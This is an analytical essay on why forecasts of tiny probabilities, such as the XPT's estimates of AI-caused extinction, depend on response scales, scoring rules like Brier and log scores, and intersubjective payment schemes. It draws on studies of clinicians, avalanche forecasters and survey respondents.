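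The experiment supports the XPT's choice of percentages over verbal categories or a slider. However, its lowest probability was 2%, five times the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2100, and the students could see the right answer.

Haase (2017), in *Measurement in Research on Perceptions of Probability and Risk*, describes follow-up experiments that gave students much vaguer impressions of the true probabilities. In the first of these, percentages no longer tracked the true probabilities better than the seven verbal categories did. A finer scale only helps people report distinctions they can already make. Similarly, Beuer-Krüssel and Krumpal, in *The Impact of Frequency Formats on the Measurement of Subjective Probability*, argue that frequency formats reduce errors about rare events when they make base rates available, but human extinction has no base rate.

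### Clinicians judging dangerous patients

The best evidence on trained people comes from mental health law, where courts ask clinicians how likely a patient is to become violent. In the mid-1990s, Slovic and Monahan gave people short descriptions of imaginary patients and asked for the probability that each would harm someone within three years (*Probability, Danger, and Coercion*). One group circled an answer on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The other group's scale ran from "less than 1 in 1,000" to "greater than 40%", with options at 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5% and every five points from there to 40%.

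The first participants were 191 young adults, most of them students. Their average estimate was 44% on the ordinary scale and 12% on the scale with small options. Slovic and Monahan then gave eight of the same 32 cases to 137 forensic clinicians, who had a median of 12 years in practice. The clinicians' average estimate was 41% on the ordinary scale and 19% on the scale with small options.

The students' average therefore fell by a factor of 3.7 and the clinicians' by a factor of 2.2. On a log scale, the clinicians moved about 60% as far as the students. The comparison is rough because the clinicians judged fewer cases. The averages also depend on the researchers' choice to count every answer above 40% on the second scale as 70%. Still, the effect clearly isn't limited to beginners.

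The clinicians' answers also moved by different factors for different patients. These are five of the eight cases:

| Patient | Ordinary scale | Scale with small options | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 15% | 3% | 5 |
| Case 6 | 22% | 4% | 5.5 |
| Case 8 | 39% | 15% | 2.6 |
| Case 4 | 52% | 27% | 1.9 |
| Case 5 | 63% | 38% | 1.7 |

The scale hardly changed the order of the patients. The correlation between the averages on the two scales was 0.99 across all eight cases. But offering small options spread out the low-risk cases. The clinicians' estimate for case 5, a high-risk patient, was about four times their estimate for case 1, a low-risk patient, on the ordinary scale and nearly 13 times on the scale with small options.

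Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the options as positions on a rating scale and paid little attention to the numbers beside them. The students' other answers fit this explanation well. After giving each probability, they said whether they would call the patient dangerous. The median student began to say yes at 60% on the ordinary scale and at 20% on the other scale, both of which are about 60% of the way up the list of options.

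The clinicians answered the same yes-or-no question and called about a third of the patients dangerous whichever scale they used. They wanted to force treatment on about 35%. Their opinion of who was dangerous stayed steady even though their probability estimates changed with the scale. AI experts might likewise give a very different probability on a new form while keeping the same level of concern and the same reasons for it.

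For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent summaries of actual cases to members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. Scales with more small options again produced lower estimates, even when the clinicians had some instruction in judging probabilities. The effect also persisted when the question was how many similar patients out of a given number would harm someone. These frequency questions produced lower estimates than questions about probability.

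At any given likelihood, the same clinicians rated a patient as a higher risk if the figure came from a frequency scale. *Communicating Violence Risk* reports that they were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading that 20 out of 100 such patients would be violent than after reading that violence was "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues suggested that frequencies bring more frightening images to mind.

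The same reaction could explain why people write smaller numbers in the 1-in-X format. *Communicating Violence Risk* is about how people read probabilities, whereas participants in the XPT had to produce them. But if 1 in 1,000 feels more alarming than 0.1%, a person who wants to express a given degree of alarm will choose a smaller probability in the 1-in-X format. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports experiments in which perceived risk was 30 points higher when people saw a number as "1 in x" than as a percentage. The difference may shrink as risks approach 0.1%, so we can't assume it carries over to a risk of one in a million.

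### Avalanche forecasters

Professional forecasters of physical hazards can also give numbers that are far too high. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked people in Scotland how likely a person crossing a large, steep snow slope would be to trigger an avalanche at each of five official danger levels. They randomly assigned hill-goers to answer with a percentage, a number of slopes out of 100 or a number of days out of 100. Both frequency formats produced lower estimates than percentages at the lowest danger level, but the format made no significant difference at the three highest levels.

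The researchers also questioned 19 of the 24 forecasters at the Scottish Avalanche Information Service. All 19 answered in slopes out of 100, so the study can't show whether a different format would have moved them. It does show that training in a hazard didn't give them accurate probabilities for it:

| Official danger level | Hill-goers' median | Forecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2% |
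| Moderate | 22% | 17% |
| Considerable | 50% | 50% |
| High | 70% | 74% |
| Very high | 90% | 90% |

Ebert and colleagues cite 1% as a reasonable upper limit at the "considerable" level for someone who takes no precautions. The forecasters' median was 50 times that. The slider accepted only whole numbers, which ruled out answers between 0% and 1%, but forecasters could still choose 1%. Both groups appear to have spread the five levels almost evenly along the slider, much as Slovic and Monahan's participants seem to have used positions on a list.

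The forecasters gave lower numbers than the hill-goers at the two lowest levels, where the format had affected the hill-goers' answers most. That might be a benefit of training. But the table isn't an exact comparison, because the hill-goers' medians combine all three formats, two of which tended to lower answers at these levels.

### Differently worded questions to AI researchers

AI researchers have answered extinction questions in several versions, but mostly the versions changed the wording and left the response scale alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023, is the largest example. As *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains, each participant who got an extinction question saw one of three wordings:

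- The probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.
- The same question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing that outcome.
- The first question again, but limited to "within the next 100 years".

The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the first wording, from 1,321 answers. The 10% must therefore have come from a narrower question, although AI can't be more likely to cause disaster in one particular way, or by a particular date, than to cause it at all. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Both figures are popular round numbers, so a few changed answers near the middle could have doubled the median.

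Wording and response scale affect answers in different ways. A new wording can change the event being forecast. For example, a sensible person may give extinction within 100 years a different probability from extinction at any time. A new wording can also remind people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked, such as losing control of AI systems. A new response scale changes only how people express the probability of the same event. In the earlier log-scale equation, a new event changes the believed median, while a new scale is supposed to change only the shift.

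The AI researchers typed their own numbers under all three wordings, so the AI Impacts survey doesn't show whether a 1-in-X form would have changed their estimates. For the same reason, the difference between the survey's 5% and the XPT experts' 3% can't be attributed to response format. The AI Impacts question also counted permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, while the XPT figure is for extinction alone.

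Comparisons with other surveys have similar problems. In a 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers gave probabilities for outcomes of advanced AI ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, and the median for human extinction was 2%. Asking people to consider good outcomes alongside bad ones may have lowered that figure. But the survey also took place four years earlier with a different sample, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the format.

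*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* changed the response scale by asking an audience at Harvard to choose among ranges of probability. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and answered more than two years after the researchers. The organisers had also added "unimpeded" in parentheses to the question. Because of these other differences, the tenfold difference does not measure the effect of using ranges.

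### The dispute over susceptibility

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute expected response scales to have a smaller effect on the panels, because the experts had considered views and the superforecasters were fluent with probabilities. The employee wrote that the team had thought a lot about framing effects while designing the tournament but hadn't devoted much time to this one, and that its size in the public survey surprised them.

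The commenter who had raised the issue agreed, and predicted a smaller effect for experts and an even smaller one for superforecasters, but replied that neither reason established how much smaller. An effect a hundred times weaker than the public's could still lower an estimate by a factor of thousands.

The evidence on considered views is mixed. The response form affected Fischhoff and MacGregor's respondents less after they had learned actual numbers, which supports the employee's view. But the clinicians had steady opinions about who was dangerous, and the scale still changed their numbers. The scale's effect probably depends on whether a person has settled on a number or only on an opinion. An AI researcher who has told colleagues "5%" for years would presumably write 1 in 20 on the new form, while one who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth worrying about has no number to convert.

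The commenter made a similar distinction, writing that people in effective altruism may arrive with a probability of doom already in mind but that "everyone else won't". Many of the XPT's experts had links to that movement, so the panel probably included both kinds of people. FRI could check by asking experts whether they had ever stated such a probability before, and seeing whether those who had gave more consistent answers across formats. But the format could have influenced even a settled number if the expert first chose it in a conversation that used percentages.

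The claim that superforecasters are fluent with probabilities has only indirect support. People who work with probabilities every day should rarely make the conversion errors that Cohen and colleagues found. But the clinicians didn't need to convert anything, and the response scale still affected their answers despite instruction. Superforecasters have had much more practice, but mostly with likelier events, so it may not have taught them to distinguish 0.4% from 0.04%.

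FRI researchers have studied formats for other kinds of forecast. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which Karger co-wrote, examines two ways to forecast a quantity such as a price. Forecasters can give a probability for each of several ranges, or name the values at given points in the distribution, such as its median. Extinction is a yes-or-no event, so that comparison doesn't test whether the XPT's panels would have answered differently in the 1-in-X format.

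The commenter's arithmetic is sound, but there is no direct evidence that changing the response scale moves trained people's answers by a factor of thousands. The clinicians' averages for individual patients moved by factors of up to about five. Their scales were also more alike than FRI's two forms, and most of the probabilities were far higher than the XPT's. For illustration, the public's answers on AI fell by 5.8 orders of magnitude. If AI experts moved 60% as far on a log scale, as the clinicians did relative to the students, their answers would fall by about 3.4 orders of magnitude, from 3% to roughly 1 in 90,000. Nobody has shown that the 60% applies to experts on AI, or to a form that changes both the format and the examples.

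If experts moved further than superforecasters, as the commenter predicted, the gap between them would narrow. The clinicians' answers suggest it could widen instead, because their lowest estimates fell by the largest factors and superforecasters gave lower estimates than AI experts to begin with. If both panels reacted to a scale with more small options as the clinicians did, the superforecasters' median would fall by a larger factor than the experts', unless the superforecasters' fluency with probabilities kept their answers steadier.

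## What scoring rules pay for precision below one percent

Superforecasters practiced in tournaments that scored their answers. Under the most common scoring rule, a forecaster who writes 1% instead of 0.1% loses almost no money or rank, and so has little reason to learn the difference. Superforecasters may therefore have come to the XPT with little training in very small probabilities, and the XPT didn't pay anyone for their forecasts of extinction by 2100.

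### The expected cost of a wrong answer

A proper scoring rule is a payment or penalty formula under which forecasters expect to do best by reporting their true beliefs. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q. They expect a penalty of (1 − q)² with probability p and a penalty of q² with probability 1 − p, which gives

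p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (p − q)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the forecaster's answer, so stating q instead of p worsens the score by (p − q)² on average. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, derives the same result and points out that overestimates and underestimates of the same size are penalized equally.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so it is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Here the expected cost of stating q is

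p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is also zero for an honest answer and positive for any other.

To express these score losses in dollars, suppose a forecaster earns $100 for assigning 100% to the outcome that occurs and nothing for answering 50%. One unit of Brier score is then worth $400, and one unit of log score about $144.

| Belief | Answer | Brier cost | Log cost | Brier, in money | Log, in money |
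|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 4 cents | 3 cents |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 | 3 cents | 97 cents |
| 0.38% | 3% | 0.00069 | 0.019 | 27 cents | $2.70 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.00009 | 0.0004 cents | 1.4 cents |

Overstating a risk tenfold incurs a smaller penalty than moving a 50% forecast by one percentage point under the Brier score, but a penalty more than 30 times as large under the log score.

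The third row uses the XPT's median forecasts of extinction by AI before 2100. A superforecaster who believed 0.38% but reported the experts' 3% would expect to lose 27 cents under the Brier score. An expert who believed 3% but reported the superforecasters' 0.38% would also expect to lose 27 cents under the Brier score, but $5.21 under the log score.

The log score penalises underestimates of small probabilities more than overestimates of the same size. If someone believes 1%, answers of 0.1% and 1.9% are both off by 0.9 percentage points and cost the same under the Brier score. Under the log score, answering 0.1% costs $2.03 and answering 1.9% costs 38 cents. Machete proves the general result that, of two equally large errors, the log score favours the one that expresses more uncertainty.

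The log score also pays little for precision once probabilities are small enough. For a small probability p, the expected penalty for an answer ten times too high is about 81p² under the Brier score and 6.7p under the log score. Each time p becomes ten times smaller, the Brier penalty falls by a factor of 100 and the log penalty by a factor of 10. When p is one in a million, even a hundredfold error costs only 1.4 cents under the log score, and the top prize would have to be more than $7,000 for that error to cost a dollar.

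### Answering zero

Under the Brier score, rounding a very small probability down to zero often loses less than rounding it up. Someone who believes 0.38% loses 0.6 cents by writing 0% and 1.5 cents by writing 1%. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, note that a forecast of zero beats any forecast more than twice the true probability. If the true chance of an earthquake is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero will on average outscore a forecast of 1 in 400.

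The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under the log score no number of good forecasts can make up for assigning zero probability to an event that happens. In their pre-XPT proposal for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues considered this an advantage and recommended the log score over the Brier score. They also wanted the rule to distinguish better between low probabilities.

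Some people argue that scoring rules should penalize underestimating an extinction risk more than overestimating it, because underestimating is a much worse mistake. Karger and colleagues rejected this more radical change, arguing that it would confuse forecasters and damage the credibility of their forecasts. In their view, if policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, researchers should educate the policymakers rather than change the forecasts.

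Organisers who use the log score usually limit its penalties. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) objects to very large penalties in training because beginners sometimes predict very badly and need a chance to recover. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) describes experiments that set a lower bound of 1 in 10,000 on each expert's probability and 1 in 100 million on the group's combined probability. A limit also avoids debts that few organisers could collect. With a top prize of $100, a forecaster who answered one in a million would owe about $1,900 if the event happened.

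A cap of this kind limits the loss by removing the incentive for precision below the lower bound. With a bound of 1 in 10,000, answers of 1 in 10,000, one in a million and zero all get the same score, so the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2030 would score the same as zero.

A scoring rule that is proper for earthquakes is not proper for human extinction, and no cap can fix this. If humans die out, nobody is left to pay or be paid, so forecasters who care about money need to consider only what they would get if humans survive. Under both rules that payment is highest for an answer of zero, so an expert who believed the probability was 3% and cared only about money would answer 0%.

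### Rules designed to reward precision

Most research on scoring rules assumes that the forecaster already has a belief and only needs a reason to report it. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020) ask how much effort a rule makes worthwhile before the forecaster reports. In their model, an expert estimates the chance that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and that chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expert can flip the coin as often as they like today, but each flip costs a fixed amount c. After n flips and k heads, their best estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Each extra flip improves the expected score by less than the one before, so eventually another flip isn't worth its cost.

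Neyman (2024) shows in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that the number of flips, n, grows in proportion to 1/√c, where c is the cost of each flip. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the average error is proportional to the fourth root of c. Precision is therefore expensive under any scoring rule, and halving the error requires flips that are 16 times cheaper or, equivalently, prizes that are 16 times larger.

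The shape of the rule determines the rest. Let G(x) be the score that an expert with belief x expects, and G″(x) its curvature. When flips are cheap, the average absolute error is proportional to what Neyman calls an incentivization index:

∫ (x(1 − x)/G″(x))^(1/4) dx, with the integral running from 0 to 1

A lower index means a smaller error. The expert gains more from a finer estimate where G curves more sharply. The Brier score has the same curvature everywhere, while the log score's curvature is proportional to 1/(x(1 − x)), so it rises steeply as x approaches 0 or 1. To compare rules fairly, Neyman scales them so that an expert who never flips the coin has an expected score of 0 and one who knows its bias has an expected score of 1.

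The best rule depends on how much large errors matter. For the average absolute or squared error, a rule that gives a score of −√((1 − f)/f), where f is the probability given to what happened, is close to the best possible. The log score is close to the best for the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors much more weight. The Brier score is close to the best only at around the 16th power, which depends almost entirely on the largest errors. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) likewise finds that the quadratic rule, of which the Brier score is a version, can be very far from optimal.

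The table below shows how much a tenfold overestimate costs on the same $100 scale. The last row shows the loss, compared with a perfect forecast, when someone gives an event a one-in-a-million chance and it happens.

| | Brier | Log | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 0.1%, answers 1% | 3 cents | 97 cents | $4.71 |
| Believes 0.01%, answers 0.1% | 0.03 cents | 10 cents | $1.48 |
| Believes 0.0001%, answers 0.001% | 0.000003 cents | 0.1 cents | 15 cents |
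| Answers 0.0001%, and it happens | $400 | $1,993 | $100,000 |

The square-root rule still pays something for precision at one in a million, because its cost falls only about threefold each time the belief gets ten times smaller. But it also exposes a forecaster to a $100,000 loss in a contest for $100. A one-in-a-million event contributes only a millionth of its penalty to the expected score, so the penalty has to be enormous to give anyone a financial reason to think about the event.

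The coin model is also less relevant to extinction than its title might suggest. It measures errors in percentage points, so confusing 0.1% with 1% counts as a smaller error than confusing 50% with 51%. Only one coin in a hundred has a bias below 1%. A rule designed for rare events would start from small probabilities and measure errors as ratios.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, describe the choice of rule as a value judgement. They compare rules by how much higher a forecaster scores if an event happens than if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, this difference changes linearly with the forecast, so moving an answer from 1% to 0.1% has the same effect on it as moving from 50% to 49.1%. Under the log rule, it changes much faster near zero. Organisers who choose the log rule over the quadratic rule are in effect treating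 1% and 0.1% as quite different rather than very similar.

Readers of the XPT choose between the same two scales when they describe the disagreement about AI as a factor of 7.9 or as 2.62 percentage points. Neyman and Roughgarden show that each scoring rule also has a matching way to combine forecasts. The quadratic rule matches the ordinary average, which turns forecasts of 1% and 0.01% into 0.505%, while the log rule matches a geometric average, which gives about 0.1%. FRI mostly avoided this choice by reporting medians, since the middle forecast is the same on either scale.

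### Scores that depend on the competition

Earthquake forecasters have to rank models that give very low probabilities. Serafini and colleagues studied the "parimutuel gambling score", which the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international project, has used to compare such models. The score treats each forecast as a bet. If a model gives a 1% chance of an earthquake, 1% of its stake goes on an earthquake and 99% on no earthquake, and the winning bets share the pot.

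The method doesn't need a reference model, but Serafini and colleagues prove that it is generally improper. Suppose a large group of rival models forecasts an average 1% chance of an earthquake, while you believe the chance is 0.1%. A dollar staked on an earthquake would return about $100 if one happened, so it is worth 10 cents to you. A dollar staked against one is worth about $1.01. You would maximize your expected return by putting everything on "no earthquake", which means forecasting 0% instead of the 0.1% you believe. If the rivals' average were below your belief, you would have a reason to exaggerate the probability.

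Serafini and colleagues compared the scores using a true probability of 1 in 1,000, close to an estimate for a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck. They recommend proper scores with confidence intervals, which let an analyst conclude that the data aren't enough to rank two models. They think the log score may suit alarm systems, where overconfidence can lead to deaths.

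Forecasting contests for people can have similar faults. Sempere and Lawsen report that the scoring rule used by Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, isn't proper. They also argue that prizes for the top few places in Metaculus tournaments encourage people to distort their probabilities. For example, if an event is unlikely, someone who answers 0% will usually finish ahead of someone who honestly answers 0.5%, so a forecaster who wants first place may answer 0% and accept a small chance of finishing last.

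### What the XPT paid for

The XPT paid for accuracy on its short-run questions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger says that FRI put grant money in escrow for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, but he doesn't name the rule. He and his co-authors had recommended the log score a few months before the tournament, so the XPT may have used it.

The choice of rule matters most when something unlikely happens, as it did on one of these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and that domain experts gave it 8.6%. On the $100 scale, the superforecasters would lose about $48 more than the experts under the Brier score and about $190 more under the log score.

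For questions about 2100, FRI thought that few people would care about a $10 reward so far in the future. It asked forecasters for three answers:

- their own belief, for which it paid nothing
- what they thought superforecasters would say, for which it paid by accuracy
- what they thought domain experts would say, for which it also paid by accuracy

The published medians for extinction come from the unpaid answers. No scoring rule gave a superforecaster a reason to prefer 0.38% to 0.1%, or an expert a reason to prefer 3% to 1%. So the Brier score's weakness at small probabilities can't have produced the gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 through the XPT's payments. Extinction before 2030 might be an exception, if FRI scores those forecasts against events. But even with the log score and a $100 prize, a superforecaster who believed the group's median of 0.0001% would expect to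 lose less than 3 cents by copying the experts' 0.02%.

Not paying for answers removes the incentive to write zero, which is an advantage when the event is extinction, but it also removes any financial reason to think hard. Participants still had other reasons to take the questions seriously, because they had to defend their views to teammates and many cared about the subject.

### Paying people to predict one another

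FRI's paid questions use intersubjective scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting what another group will say. This is useful when the event itself can't be resolved in time. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, developed a version in which accurate forecasters split into two teams. Each person predicts the other team's median, and closer predictions earn larger prizes.

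The method depends on people expecting others to look for the truth. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win money only if they all give the same answer. They could agree on zero without doing any work, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 500 million after careful modelling. Once they all expect the same answer, none gains by giving a different one, even if the shared answer is wrong. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, they can match her only by doing it too.

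Karger and colleagues also give a formal model, in which a forecaster who states f gets

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, and C(e) is the disutility of effort e. α and π measure how much the forecaster cares about being right and about the prize, respectively. Each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased signal of θ. Their best guess at the truth is also their best guess at what others will say, so they report it.

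The assumption of unbiased signals is doubtful for very small probabilities. If a percentage form makes everyone's answers ten times too high, f̄ is also ten times too high, and the prize rewards people for matching the error. The model also squares the distance between forecasts, as the Brier score does. Predicting 1% when the other group's answer is 0.1% therefore incurs the same penalty as predicting 50.9% when it is 50%. Organisers could avoid this by measuring the distance on a log scale.

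Karger and colleagues discuss several ways forecasters' answers might depart from their true beliefs. Forecasters might expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias. According to the paper, this shouldn't improve their scores when the other team consists of people with strong records. Forecasters might also ignore evidence they think the others haven't seen. But in a team of 50, if each member has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that nobody does is only 0.5%.

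They tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited through Prolific. The participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Karger and colleagues randomly told each person one of three things:

- The most accurate forecasters would win $100, with accuracy measured by a Brier score.
- The people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters would win $100.
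- A random draw would decide who won $100.

The table gives the median error in each group, in standard deviations relative to the random-draw group's average. Lower numbers are better. The 17 superforecasters faced the same terms as the Brier group.

| Group | Error in the central forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
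| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecast, people paid to predict superforecasters' forecasts (the reciprocal group) did as well as people paid to predict the outcome (the Brier group), and both did better than people with no incentive. Across all five percentiles, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group. The experiment is good evidence that paying people to predict the forecasts of accurate forecasters can improve ordinary forecasts.

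The experiment is much weaker evidence about extinction. The lowest percentile participants had to give was the 5th, so the experiment didn't test any probability as low as even the experts' 3%. The five-percentile measure is also a poor test of how people judge unlikely outcomes. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the true value, so someone would get the best expected score by giving their average forecast for all five percentiles. And participants were predicting things they could look up and follow, such as oil prices, so they had shared evidence to converge on.

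Paying forecasters to predict a group's median can also reproduce the group's rounding. Suppose most experts believe the risk is about 0.6% but write 1% because they think of it as the normal small number. A forecaster paid for predicting the experts' median should answer 1%, even if they know the experts are rounding, because the more accurate 0.6% would lose money. If two groups predict each other, a round number can be the easiest one to agree on, like the 100 million in the pandemic example. In the XPT, 5% would have been an obvious candidate, since it appeared four times in the list of earlier forecasts about AI.

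Karger says the choice of group is crucial. Someone paid to predict a random New Yorker's view of a complicated question might sensibly answer 50%. Superforecasters and experts are better targets, but the method would need their medians to be accurate at very low probabilities, and nobody has shown that they are.

The paid answers are still informative. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of extinction, possibly because people with better judgement think the risk is lower. Alternatively, people often expect others to think as they do, and anyone with a low estimate who did this would have predicted the superforecasters' low medians well.

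### Habits from other tournaments

The usual scoring rules could still have affected the XPT through habits that forecasters learned elsewhere. Forecasters who have been paid by Brier score for years have had almost no financial reason to distinguish 0.4% from 0.04%, and might keep treating them as the same number when no money depends on the answer. A superforecaster who believed 3% but habitually wrote 0.38% would have lost an average of 27 cents on each $100 question. A Brier-scored tournament would therefore have done little to correct this habit, even though it is large enough to explain the whole gap on AI.

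There is no direct evidence that superforecasters habitually go no lower than 1% or 0.1%. Their forecasts lost accuracy when Friedman and colleagues rounded them, which suggests that most superforecasters took more care than the scoring rules required. Their one-in-a-million median in the XPT is also evidence against such a habit.

The XPT's scores also give no sign that learning to score well pushed people's extinction estimates down. If it had, one might expect the most accurate forecasters to have the lowest estimates, but accuracy had no significant correlation with estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. This is weak evidence, because FRI had scored only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions by 2025, many of them about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1% can't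 easily show who was careful with small numbers.

Any effect could go in either direction. The Brier score barely penalizes an answer of zero for a very unlikely event, which could lower superforecasters' estimates and widen the gap with the experts. Websites that don't accept answers below 0.1% or 1% could instead get forecasters used to giving higher answers and raise their estimates. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning forecasters to several months of practice paid under either the Brier score or the log score, then asking both groups the same unpaid questions about very unlikely events. If the groups' answers differed, the scoring rule would have changed how people use small numbers even after the payments stopped.

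## Testing forecasters on rare events whose frequency is known

When one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the event usually does not happen, so a single outcome rarely shows which of them judged better. To compare them, a researcher must either score them on a great many questions or use questions whose true probability is known. Neither is possible for extinction, so researchers test people on other unlikely events and hope that the skill carries over.

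### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the true chance of each event is 0.1%. One forecaster says 0.1% every time and another says 1%. When an event doesn't happen, the first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the second gave it 99%, which is very slight evidence for the first. When an event does happen, the second forecaster gave it ten times the probability that the first did. Natural logarithms let us add this evidence up, in units called nats:

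- no event (99.9% of the time): ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905 nats for the first forecaster
- event (0.1% of the time): ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 nats for the second forecaster

The evidence in favour of the first forecaster averages 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303, or about 0.0067 nats per event. Odds of 20 to 1 require ln 20, or 3.0 nats, which takes about 450 events. The average per event also equals the expected loss in log score from a wrong answer.

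| True chance | Wrong forecast | Nats per event | Events for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.49 | 6 |
| 0.38% | 3% | 0.019 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.0067 | 450 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000094 | 32,000 |

The second row uses the XPT's median forecasts for extinction by AI before 2100. The tournament had 172 questions. Even if all of them had been about events with a true probability of 0.38%, they would barely have been enough to show that a forecaster who said 3% was estimating too high.

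These counts are averages, and results would vary from test to test. With 450 events at 0.1%, there is a 64% chance that none happens, in which case the evidence favours the better forecaster by about 59 to 1. There is a 29% chance that exactly one happens, which reduces the ratio to about 6 to 1. If two happen, the evidence slightly favours the worse forecaster.

The events also have to be independent. If a researcher wrote 450 questions about ways a particular war might start and the war didn't happen, they would all resolve the same way, and we would learn little more from them than from one question.

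### The bee-sting exercise

Researchers can check estimates of small probabilities against official death records, which cover hundreds of millions of people and so already contain the thousands of outcomes that researchers would otherwise have to wait for. If someone says 1 in 1,000 and the records show 1 in 50,000, a single question is enough to show that the answer was 50 times too high. Some of the recorded frequencies are very low. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) give annual risks of death in the United States of 1 in 3.5 million for terrorism, 1 in 8 million for floods and 1 in 9 million for earthquakes.

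Karger tried the method on Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing him for 80,000 Hours. He asked for the chance that a given person in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting:

1. Rodriguez guessed that it was lower than 1 in a million.
2. Karger told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, and asked whether that changed her answer.
3. She reasoned that few people die from lightning nowadays and that allergies to stings are probably more common, and moved to 1 in 70,000.
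4. Karger suggested bicycle accidents as a further comparison, and she agreed that they were likelier than stings.
5. He gave the true figure as around 1 in 50,000.

Her first answer was at least 20 times too low, while her second was off by a factor of only 1.4. Anchoring on the lightning figure can't fully explain the improvement, because it would have pulled her towards 1 in 300,000 and she went well past that. She used the figure to reason about stings. But this was one person answering one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the comparison would help on average, or even whether people do better after thinking hard than when they give the first answer that comes to mind.

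The exercise also shows that a badly worded question can make a good judge of probability look wrong by a factor of 80. A lifetime risk of 1 in 50,000 is roughly 1 in 4 million per year, so "lower than one in a million" would have been correct as an annual risk. Rodriguez had asked Karger whether he meant "ever in their life", but Karger's reply mentioned both a single year's records and the chance that a given person dies this way.

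With ten or twenty such questions, a researcher could estimate each person's average error and how closely their answers track differences in frequency. The average error is the mean log ratio of the person's answers to the true frequencies. In base-10 logs, a mean of 1 indicates that the person typically overstates rare events tenfold. The second measure is the slope when the answers are plotted against the true frequencies on log scales. A slope below 1 means the person understates the ratios between frequencies, and a slope above 1 means they exaggerate them. This slope is approximately the constant γ in the log-odds account of distortion.

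A good score might still reflect knowledge of accident statistics more than skill with small numbers. Rodriguez made the deeper objection that lightning deaths have a known rate and a future nuclear catastrophe doesn't. Karger replied that Rodriguez knew neither number before the exercise, so her uncertainty about the two was similar in that respect. He agreed that the leap from events with a base rate (a record of how often they happen) to events without one is hard to understand.

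### Steps towards events without a record

Karger suggested moving in stages from events with known frequencies to extinction. A test could begin with the chance that lightning kills someone this year, then ask about the chance that it kills a random person in 50 years' time. The second question still has a base rate, but changes in technology make that rate less relevant. If people's accuracy declined gradually as the base rate became less relevant, researchers would have some idea of how badly it might decline for extinction.

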